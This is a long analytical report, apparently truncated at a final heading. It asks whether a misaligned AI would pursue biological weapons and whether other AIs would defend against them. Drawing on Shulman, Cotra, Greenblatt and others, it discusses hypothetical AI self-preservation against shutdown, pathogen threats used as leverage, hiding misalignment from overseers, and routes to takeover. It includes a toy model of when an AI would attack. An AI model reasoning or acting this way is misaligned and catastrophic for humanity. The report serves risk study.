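# Would a Misaligned AI Pursue Biological Weapons, and Would Other AI Systems Help Defend Against Them?

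## Misaligned AI, biological weapons and the three questions at issue

A biological weapon is a pathogen (an organism or virus that causes disease) or a biological toxin that someone has prepared for deliberate harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count fifteen countries that developed such weapons during the twentieth century, and a few terrorist groups have tried. A newer worry is that an AI system might one day make or release a pathogen for its own purposes, against the wishes of the people who built it. Well-informed people disagree about how likely that is, and about whether other AI systems would help detect, block and treat the disease.

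*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others, describes a misaligned AI using biological weapons against humanity. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spreads factories and solar panels across the planet until the remaining people get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors. The scenario is fiction, but serious people share the worry behind it. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, by the journalist Stephen Witt (2025), reports that Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited living researcher in any field, had trouble sleeping over the thought that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity. On this view, a pathogen is an obvious tool for an AI whose plans do not include people.

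Sceptics reply that such a capable system would have better options than a plague, and that other capable systems would exist too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, develops the second point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

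### Misalignment and misuse

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, describes the problem as a mismatch between what people truly intend and how the system understands and behaves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a system with no feelings about people could still harm them if doing so improved its chances of completing a task. Consensus-1 is misaligned in this sense, since nobody asked it to kill anyone.

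Misuse is harm in which a person supplies the harmful goal and an AI helps them pursue it. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. If a chatbot had helped a member with the attack when asked, that would have been misuse, because the goal was the cult's.

Most of the literature treats human misuse of AI separately from misaligned AI. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers catastrophes that stem from human decisions and excludes those in which an AI acts against its operators. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional harm by humans, but its model of a sudden loss of control over AI also includes bioweapons created by the AI.

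Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Someone might deliberately release an AI agent with instructions to cause destruction, which would begin as misuse but could continue without any further human decision. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as very capable people across the board), points out that some techniques for making a system do what its users want will make it more dangerous if the users have dangerous aims. A developer who had completely solved misalignment would still have to guard against misuse.

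Nearly all the work on AI and biological weapons concerns misuse by people, such as members of a cult, partly because people have used biological weapons and no AI has. Misuse is also easier to measure. Researchers can give novices a set of laboratory tasks, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and compare the results. There are also practical ways to guard against misuse, such as screening orders of synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter calling for laws that require firms to check these orders. According to the text printed in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the signatories are concerned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept "bad actors"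 from obtaining biological weapons.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names a killer pathogen as the worst risk. The scenario Axios then describes starts with a human attacker, so the leaders' answers may not support Bengio's nightmare.

Work on loss of control has the opposite gap. Chin observes that people who argue a sudden takeover is likely typically do not spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. They argue that disaster is the default once a superintelligence exists, and concentrate on preventing one from existing or on making its goals safe. For his own diagram of this case, Chin had to borrow the plot from a work of fiction. The subject of this report therefore falls between a detailed literature about people with pathogens and a more abstract one about AI systems with bad goals.

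Some findings about misuse apply whether a person or an AI intends the harm. These include findings about virology, how much laboratory work still needs trained people, how reliably DNA firms screen their orders, and how fast an outbreak grows. *Misalignment or misuse?* goes further, arguing that an AGI can by definition do what groups of very capable people can do, and that since such groups could cause massive damage with biological weapons, an AGI could too. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves open when such a system will exist and whether it would have the facilities, materials and laboratory workers that a group of capable people can usually find.

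Other findings from misuse research do not transfer to an AI acting alone. The standard measure in that research is uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system over what the same person achieves without it. An AI acting alone has no such baseline. The rarity of bioterrorism, the most reassuring fact about it, does not carry over either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet there are hardly any attacks. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told the magazine that this is because most people do not want to do terrorism. Because this is evidence about human motives, it reveals very little about a system whose motives, if it has any, came from training.

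Many existing safeguards also aim at the human user. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review of AI risks, describes the restrictions that Anthropic places on its more capable models as specifically designed to limit misuse for weapons of this kind. A model can stop a person by refusing a dangerous request, but refusal offers no protection when a model acts without a request. Checks in the physical world, such as the screening of DNA orders, look more robust because they can flag a suspicious order whether a person or an AI placed it.

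### What sets a pathogen apart

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts AI-enabled bioweapons in a different class from conventional weapons, whose effects stay local, because a contagious pathogen multiplies inside each person it infects and spreads wherever those people go. To show how fast this can happen, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans had caught omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, a hundred days after scientists first detected and sequenced it.

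Not every biological weapon behaves like this. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected seventeen others. Anthrax does not ordinarily pass from one person to another, so only people exposed to the spores fell ill. When people talk about a pathogen that could threaten whole populations, they mean a contagious one.

The source of an outbreak can also be hard to identify, because people may first fall ill far from where it started and a natural origin is always a possible explanation. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox using blankets. Transformer recounts that about a hundred people died in the Ohio Country that year, and it remains unclear how many of those deaths resulted from Amherst's plan rather than other outbreaks. This uncertainty might appeal to any attacker that expected retaliation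 or needed to keep its operators from noticing. An attacker might still be identified, however. Investigators of the anthrax letters concluded that they had found the perpetrator, someone with access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment.

Epidemiologists measure how readily an infection spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 new cases, those lead to 9, and those to 27. Round *n* of infection has 3ⁿ cases, so the twentieth would have about 3.5 billion, although no real outbreak keeps growing at that rate, because people become immune and change how they behave. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. With R at 0.5, 100 cases lead to 50, and those lead to 25. R does not include the time between rounds, which matters to defenders at least as much as R itself. Three rounds may take a week or some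 months, depending on the disease.

A countermeasure is anything that prevents, detects or treats infection, from air filters to vaccines. Those that slow transmission reduce R, and several together can reduce it greatly. In Vitalik Buterin's illustrative figures, cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, promptly warning infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He concludes that such measures would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Textbooks usually give measles an R of 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, so at the top of that range the measures would only bring R down to 1, the point at which an outbreak holds steady. Multiplying the figures also assumes that each measure works fully alongside the others and that nearly everyone adopts them. Still, a disease with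 an R of 3 would be far easier to stop, because it dies out after slightly more than a threefold reduction.

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause a given harm compared with preventing it. For biology, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) frames the question as whether it is easier to develop deadly pathogens or to protect people against them. One much-used comparison heavily favours the attacker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites estimates of around $100,000 to develop a new virus and over $1 billion to create a vaccine against it, a ratio of roughly ten thousand to one. However, this compares a virus with the most expensive kind of defence. It leaves out filters and masks, which work against many airborne diseases at once, including ones that nobody has yet seen.

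The same argument has run for longer in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attackers and defenders there as unsettled, because the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender find and patch it. According to the report, the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to the models and what research receives funding. In biology, too, the same skills can help both sides, but defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and vaccinate people rather than send out a software update.

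### Three outcomes

Arguments about AI and pathogens often slide between three outcomes of very different size.

The smallest is a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge AI risks on a scale whose top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. A financial disaster in which nobody died would therefore qualify. Chin sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Natural disease has passed both thresholds many times.

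Loss of human control is a separate matter. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of human affairs and people cannot take it back. A takeover might involve a pandemic or no violence at all. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent loss of human influence in which people could still survive and even prosper. Disease has helped one group conquer another without wiping it out. In 1519 and 1520, while the Spanish were overthrowing the Aztec empire, a smallpox epidemic they had not planned killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs.

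Extinction means that nobody is left. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of extinction needs separate support, because people live in scattered places and varied conditions, and some could adapt after almost any disaster. An argument that humanity would go extinct has to show why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Humanity survived the Black Death, which killed as many as 200 million people by the estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues use, equivalent to some four billion today.

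The disagreement over *AI 2027* is much smaller when these are kept separate. Vitalik Buterin denies that a bioweapon would let an AI wipe out humanity as cleanly as it does in the story. But he grants that a biological war waged by an AI would be "extremely dangerous", so it is a misreading to say he thinks pathogens pose no catastrophic threat. The opposite mistake is to treat experts' estimates of catastrophe as estimates of extinction.

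### Would it want to, could it, and would defence hold?

One question is whether a misaligned AI would want biological weapons, where "want" describes the ends its behaviour steers towards and implies no feelings. The first kind of evidence is argument, mainly about instrumental goals, which are things worth having for almost any purpose, such as staying in operation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects several such arguments, many of them based on properties that advanced systems may have, such as autonomy, deception and long-term planning. History provides an indirect check by showing when states and groups have thought biological weapons worth the trouble. Researchers have also observed AI systems in staged tests, and some systems have misbehaved in real incidents, but deceiving testers does not show that an AI has any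 interest in pathogens.

One question is whether a misaligned AI could carry out a biological attack. The evidence includes tests of AI systems' biological knowledge, laboratory trials with human volunteers and studies of how much physical work an AI could arrange without willing helpers. AI systems already outscore expert virologists on some technical questions, yet even the signatories of the DNA letter call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen real attacks, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what has stopped people.

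Whether defence would hold is partly a technical question, and there are data on how quickly laboratories detect new diseases, design vaccines and produce them. It is also a question of loyalty. Buterin's second-strongest AI helps only if it works for people, and it might instead cooperate with the attacker or quietly do its job badly. The evidence on loyalty is mostly arguments and experiments in which several AI systems interact. Expert forecasts bear on all three questions at once, so it is hard to tell which one a forecaster had in mind.

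Multiplying a separate probability for each question would be a mistake, because the answers depend on one another. An AI that expected its attack to fail would have less reason to attempt it. Vitalik Buterin rests much of his case on this point, arguing that defences that would probably make an attack at least partly fail could deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

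## Arguments that an AI would or would not want a pathogen

The usual argument that an AI would want a pathogen starts from a goal that sounds harmless and reaches a weapon through a series of practical steps. Hardly anyone who worries about this expects a developer to train an AI that likes disease. The early steps are fairly convincing, but the later ones depend on the AI's circumstances, above all on whether it could manage without people. Much of the disagreement is about these later steps.

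### From a harmless goal to a weapon

Suppose a company gives a very capable AI a long task, such as designing better batteries. The AI cannot finish if someone switches it off, and it will probably get further with more computers, electricity and money. Staying in operation and gaining resources are therefore instrumental goals for almost any long task, and an AI might pursue them even though nobody programmed them in. Bengio adds control over the AI's surroundings, because understanding and controlling them gives it a better chance of achieving its other goals.

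An AI could come to protect itself in other ways. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes systems that cheat by seizing the mechanism that delivers their rewards. To continue receiving rewards, such a system would have to keep running and keep people away from the mechanism. Someone who would welcome rule by AI might also deliberately give a system the goal of survival.

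People can threaten an AI's survival by shutting it down, and they can limit its resources by occupying land and using energy that it could use. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than monitoring them all well enough to stop them from building a rival.

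A pathogen looks useful to a misaligned AI because it harms people but leaves data centres, power stations and factories standing. A nuclear war would wreck much of the infrastructure the AI wanted to keep. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, gave a related reason in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He expects an AI with great intellectual ability but few possessions to favour plans that rely on knowledge, and his main example is hacking. He thinks biological weapons depend less than other weapons of mass destruction on heavy industry such as centrifuges and uranium mines.

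Bengio also gives an example in which the AI does not need to care about its own survival. Someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm and people were the main obstacle. It is hard to believe the AI would do this through a misunderstanding, since a system able to design the virus would surely know that nobody wanted one. The example is more plausible if the AI understands the request and pursues the literal goal anyway.

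All these versions are weakest where they move from "people are an obstacle" to "kill them". If the instrumental argument is right, a misaligned AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or otherwise interfering, but it might do so by hiding, copying itself elsewhere or making itself indispensable. Bengio accepts that a conflict of goals may lead to harm but need not, and he writes that a self-preserving AI might either control people or get rid of them. The argument needs further premises to show that the AI would have a reason to kill people, and still more to show that disease would be the best way to do it.

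Bengio singles out disease because, he argues, attackers choose their weapon and a biological one gives them a large advantage. They can prepare it in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders struggle to find a cure. He is replying to a popular argument that, if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. In his view, people seldom use biological weapons in war because the attackers could fall ill too. Even attackers who had a cure could not rely on it, since the pathogen would mutate as it spread. An AI cannot catch a disease, so this fear would not hold it back.

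Bengio is right that an AI cannot fall ill, but this only removes a reason against using a pathogen and does not supply a reason to use one. He is describing an AI that already intends to eliminate humanity. An epidemic could also deprive an AI of the engineers who keep its power supply running, so the AI may have its own reasons to fear one. Bengio does not examine whether fear of infection is what restrained human attackers, which is a question about the history of weapons programmes.

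### A weapon the AI might never use

Shulman argues that a pathogen could be useful to an AI as a deterrent, even if it never released one. If people found out that their AI systems were working against them, the obvious response would be to destroy the data centres. Shulman asks whether a government would give that order if the AI had shown that it could kill most of the country's citizens in return. He argues that an AI with such a weapon would be "playing at the level of the superpowers" in terms of mutually assured destruction.

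Patel objected that a government ought to prefer even terrible losses to giving up power for good, since the AI would obviously be using the threat to take over. Shulman answered that the choice would look less clear to the people making it, who would be weighing certain death now against a promise of good treatment that might be true and some hope of catching up later. He argued that the threat would hold off attacks while the AI built robots and factories that could run without people, but he did not claim that the threat alone would win the AI control of the world. He also imagined a disease that killed everyone except those who surrendered and got the AI's protection, which would make surrender look like the only way to survive.

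For the threat to work, people have to know about it. A secret weapon might be useful in a surprise attack, but it does not deter anyone. People also have to believe that the weapon exists and works, that the AI would use it, and that the AI would hold back if they complied.

Anyone can claim to have a terrible pathogen, so governments would want evidence that the AI's weapon works. Evidence good enough to convince them might also help them prepare a defence. Patel suggested a harmless demonstration, such as an agent that turned everybody blue. That might convince people, but it would also give every government a strong reason to start work on countermeasures at once.

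The AI would also have to persuade people that it would carry out the threat. If it needed human workers to keep its computers running, using the weapon would destroy the AI too. Such a threat can still be credible, as it is when nuclear powers threaten each other with mutual ruin. Shulman suspects that an AI might care less about such ruin than a human government does. Developers constantly create and discard copies of a model during training, so he thinks the goals that survive this process are unlikely to centre on preserving any one copy. An AI with such goals could accept the loss of nearly all its copies if a few survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy.

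Shulman calls that equipment a seed. An AI that had one could use weapons of mass destruction without much fear of retaliation. He admits that needing a seed is a very extreme technological demand. With current technology, the seed would have to be very large, because making advanced chips takes enormous supply chains. A compact one would need technology that the AI had not yet developed.

The AI's promise to hold back might be the hardest part to make believable. Shulman concedes that people would struggle to tell whether the AI meant to treat them well. If they concluded that it would kill them as soon as it no longer needed them, giving in would only delay their deaths, and they might as well fight.

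Making the threat would also reveal to everyone that the AI is misaligned, and it would lose the trust that gave it access to computers, money and laboratories. Large data centres are few and easy to find, and Shulman thinks they would be most vulnerable early on, so he expects a takeover to begin in secret if it can. An AI that hid its misalignment could let people build the robots and automated armies it needed. It might then take over without a pathogen, by having those machines disobey an order.

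On Shulman's account, biological threats are useful mainly to an AI that needs to act quickly. It might expect a newer model to replace it, or fear that someone would uncover its plans before the robots were ready. This narrows the argument considerably but doesn't refute it, because AI companies replace their models often.

### Machines that still need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tries to define when this would no longer be true. She describes a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots supporting it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In the version on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AIs would have to reach this point before killing everyone, or they would be "taking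 themselves down with us".

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calls killing all humans suicide for the AI, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. The post disputes a well-known scenario in which everyone on Earth suddenly falls over dead and the AI has won, and it points out that both sides can lose a conflict.

To be self-sufficient, AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves from hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly could not do all this yet, but she thought they might within five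 years and more likely than not would within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about small robots that delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots are much harder to build than delivery robots because they need hands that can pick up objects without crushing them, and they have to keep working for years. Cotra replied that companies already make thousands of humanoid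 robots, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their software probably limits them more than their bodies do. If so, progress in AI would make existing robots far more useful.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of workers know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answered that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this kind of work, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. I think the answer depends on how fast robots improve, which people will be able to observe but neither of them can settle by argument.

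Whether an AI would want a pathogen depends as much on how many people it still needs as on the date. Cotra raised the possibility of an AI population that relied on about a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI told them. Lee thought the number would be more like tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine. An AI might shelter a thousand workers from an epidemic, but tens of millions in particular jobs on every continent would be much harder to protect, so a pandemic would be a very poor weapon for an AI that needed them.

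However, an AI's dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than it first appears. A critic replying to the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooked obvious ways to partly reduce this dependence. He suggested imagining what a person with some influence, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could do in advance to help an AI keep running without people. Cotra also points out that AIs might take over while still relying on human workers, by manipulating or coercing them.

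Dependence on humans does not restrain an AI that places no value on its own future, either. An AI that only wants a result next week loses little if the power fails next year. An AI could also overestimate how well it would manage without humans. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining humans are replaceable, which would make this mistake easy.

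### Quieter routes to the same end

Even an AI that could do without people would have to avoid discovery while it prepared. Shulman, who takes the danger of a takeover very seriously, told Patel that an AI conspiracy would be harder to carry out than any human coup. The AIs would have to do good work whenever people could check it, including work on how to suppress a robot rebellion. Developers could set up situations that tempt a disloyal system to reveal itself, and reward systems for exposing evidence of a plot. But he also noted that AIs may be very clever and that computer security is much worse than physical security.

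A biological project would increase a misaligned AI's risk of being detected. An AI that plots entirely on computers it controls may leave few traces elsewhere, but a pathogen has to exist physically, and suppliers and laboratory staff might notice it.

An AI also has easier ways to gain power. Shulman describes an AI stealing cryptocurrency and hiring people who do not know whom they work for. It could also offer advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind in the AI race, in return for land, workers and computers. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman replied that each government might fear that a rival would take the deal first. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies who resented the Aztecs made up most of the conquering force and were gradually subjugated afterwards.

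If governments and companies keep handing decisions to an AI because it makes them well, it could acquire most of what it needs legally and with everyone's consent. This seems to me the most serious objection to the idea that a misaligned AI would pursue a pathogen, since gaining resources by consent doesn't provoke resistance. But it takes time, and people can withdraw the authority they have given. Shulman also argues that an AI could combine methods, for example by using a biological threat to strengthen its position in a negotiation. Quieter routes make a pathogen less likely to be the AI's first choice, but they don't rule it out as a fallback.

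Trade gives an AI another reason to leave people alone, at least while they have something to offer. Bengio partly accepts this, but argues that deals hold when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and that a superintelligence might well be confident. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once cars could do their work. He argues that an AI able to turn the matter people are made of into a better trading partner would have no economic reason to keep them alive.

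Both replies concern an AI that is already far stronger than humanity. If AI systems improve gradually, there may be a long period in which they gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them. Trade is a good reason to expect peace during that period, but not to expect it to last forever.

### Would a takeover kill people at all?

Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that it would consume the energy stored in plants and animals, and that people would die anyway if it enclosed the sun to collect the sunlight. Although space holds far more energy than the Earth, the AI could take both.

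Paul Christiano, another prominent AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that Soares should have compared quantities. He guessed that killing humanity would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. If so, even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh the gain. Human societies already spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year by Christiano's estimate, on many things they care about only slightly.

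Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no such preference. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference with an altered copy of humanity. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also argued that leaving people alone would be risky for the AI, because they might build a rival. Another commenter thought the AI could manage this risk with few resources, because an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

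Christiano estimated around a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, and he thought war was a more likely cause than indifference. AIs fighting one another might seize resources from people to gain a few days' advantage. A weak AI might find that killing most humans was the easiest way to win, or it might make threats and carry them out.

That distinction matters more for pathogens than the argument about the sun does, because an AI powerful enough to enclose the sun does not need a disease to deal with humanity, but one that is struggling to win might.

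Ryan Greenblatt developed the same distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He separates deaths that help the AI seize or keep power from deaths that its industry causes as a side effect, and he attributes a smaller share to AIs that actively want to harm people. A very slight wish to keep people alive could prevent most of the industrial deaths, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. It would do much less to prevent killings that improved the AI's chance of victory, because an AI would have to care about people a good deal to accept a greater risk of defeat for their sake.

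Greenblatt gave rough estimates that all assume a takeover has happened. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%. If industry does not cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill around a quarter of people on average. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

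He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, since they would find it harder to win without killing. If there are many rogue AIs, at least one is also more likely to benefit from mass deaths, for example through a pandemic. But he notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during the transition.

One reader of the post accepted its reasoning but gave very different probabilities. He put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, and most of that came from the chance that it would one day trade with aliens who cared about people. He thought training alone had about a 1% chance of producing the right kind of concern. He argued that developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. That is a fair challenge, but it depends on concern for people being all or nothing. A system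 could plausibly learn some concern for people along with other goals that conflict with it.

### A toy calculation

A simple model with invented numbers combines several of these considerations. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to the AI and a failed attack is worth 0, because people then shut the AI down. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds, *s* the chance that the AI can then carry on without people, and *c* the value of continuing to cooperate. The AI attacks only if *p* × *s* exceeds *c*.

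| Situation | *p* | *s* | *p* × *s* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on people | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | No attack |
| The AI is nearly self-sufficient | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.3 | Attack |
| The AI is nearly self-sufficient, but defences are better | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.3 | No attack |

The AI has the same goals and the same weapon in the top two rows. Only its dependence on people differs, and that is enough to make a peaceful system attack. The bottom row shows why Vitalik Buterin so strongly emphasises defence as a deterrent.

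The model holds *c* fixed, but fear of replacement would lower it. If the AI expected a 50% chance that its developers would soon retire it, *c* might fall from 0.3 to 0.15. The AI would then attack in all three situations, including the one in which it would probably not survive even if it won. Developers might try to raise *c* by meeting those of the AI's wants that are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to human hunger, which leads people to steal if they cannot get food honestly. Meeting them could remove a reason for subversion, although according to the post it may backfire with an AI that is fundamentally opposed to the people in charge.

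The model also leaves out the alternatives to an attack. If a quiet takeover were worth 0.7 to the AI, it would prefer that to an attack worth 0.57. Waiting also has value, since *s* should rise as robots spread. Any weight the AI gave to human lives would count against attacking, and the model omits the option of threatening an attack without carrying it out. The AI would also act on its own estimates of these values, so good defences would not deter it if it wrongly believed it could beat them.

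### What people are disagreeing about

Very little of this dispute is about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the catastrophic risks overstated, including bioweapons, but he agreed with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how quickly dangerous capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

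The study covers a single podcast, but the arguments about pathogens follow the same pattern. Soares and Christiano both want humanity to survive, and Cotra and Lee disagree about robots. By their reasoning, a misaligned AI would have a motive to use a pathogen if it can manage without people or does not care about its own future, and if it also expects to win and has no better way to achieve its goal. Their reasoning does not include a probability that these conditions will hold. Greenblatt's percentages are his own guesses about how AI systems will turn out, and his reader reached a much more pessimistic answer by making a different guess about what training produces.

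## What past biological weapons programmes show about motive

Greenblatt and his reader were guessing about AI systems that nobody has built yet, but many governments and a few groups have already had to decide whether to seek biological weapons and whether to use them. Of the fifteen countries that developed such weapons in the twentieth century, very few used them, and as far as anyone knows only Japan did so on a large scale. Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on why the others held back. Some of their reasons would apply to almost any attacker, but others apply only to attackers who can be infected or who have a country to defend.

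### Three cases

According to War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence policy, every American president up to Richard Nixon kept the option of retaliating with chemical or biological weapons against an enemy that had used them first. Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. In his statement, he called the consequences of biological weapons unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned that they might cause global epidemics.

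Nixon had other reasons too. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that traces the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still threaten nuclear retaliation against any country that attacked it with disease. Having these more dependable weapons made it easier to give up biological ones.

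In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. A year later it created Biopreparat, a weapons programme disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical company, according to *my best 11,600-word guess*, a history of biological weapons posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Estimates of its workforce range from about 25,000 to more than 60,000 people, and it reportedly made smallpox and plague by the ton. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, but the work continued. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed.

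Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons programme secret. A secret weapon deters nobody, so they presumably wanted it ready for a war. The Soviet Union is therefore a poor precedent for Shulman's idea of an AI that openly threatens people with a pathogen. American policy before 1969 is a closer precedent, but the Americans decided they could do without biological weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, tried biological weapons first. It had laboratories and worked on several diseases and toxins. In July 1993 it tried to infect part of Tokyo with anthrax, but nobody fell ill and the police did not detect the attempt. The cult then turned to chemical weapons. The subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others, according to Transformer.

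Aum hoped for the end of the world, which is closer than any government's aim to what people fear from a misaligned AI. Other attackers usually wanted something much smaller. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, gave 751 people salmonella to keep voters at home during a county election. In the First World War, German saboteurs infected horses and mules that the United States was shipping to the Allies. Even Japan's Unit 731, whose weapons killed tens of thousands of Chinese civilians, served an ordinary war of conquest.

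### What governments say about programmes today

The US State Department (2025) accuses two countries of currently running offensive biological weapons programmes. It judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and has continued to develop it. It also judges that North Korea has a dedicated national programme, despite having joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987.

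The department's findings on Iran and China are more cautious. It believes Iran still intends to do offensive research and could turn civilian work into weapons if its leaders asked, but it does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. It thinks China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but it lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated it. Summaries often leave out these differences. According to the notes to an interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the department says that Russia, Iran and North Korea all actively pursue biological weapons, a stronger claim than the department made about Iran.

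American intelligence agencies conclude in their 2026 threat assessment that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to make and use traditional biological weapons (quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*). That capability does not show what they intend to do.

It is hard to establish what a suspected programme is for. The State Department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort to develop a weapon that a country's leaders have approved, but a laboratory building looks much the same whatever its purpose. Satellite images show ten new buildings at Sergiev Posad, a Russian military site that worked on smallpox in the Cold War. Russian officials say the expansion is for defence. The accusations also come from a rival, the US government, which keeps most of its evidence secret and has changed its list of accused countries. The Arms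 Control Association reported that the list included Cuba and Syria during George W. Bush's presidency, but neither appears in the 2025 findings. A senior official at the time called checking compliance with the treaty a "real challenge".

If the American judgements are right, a few governments still think biological weapons are worth having, and none of them has openly used one in decades.

### Why so few attackers used them

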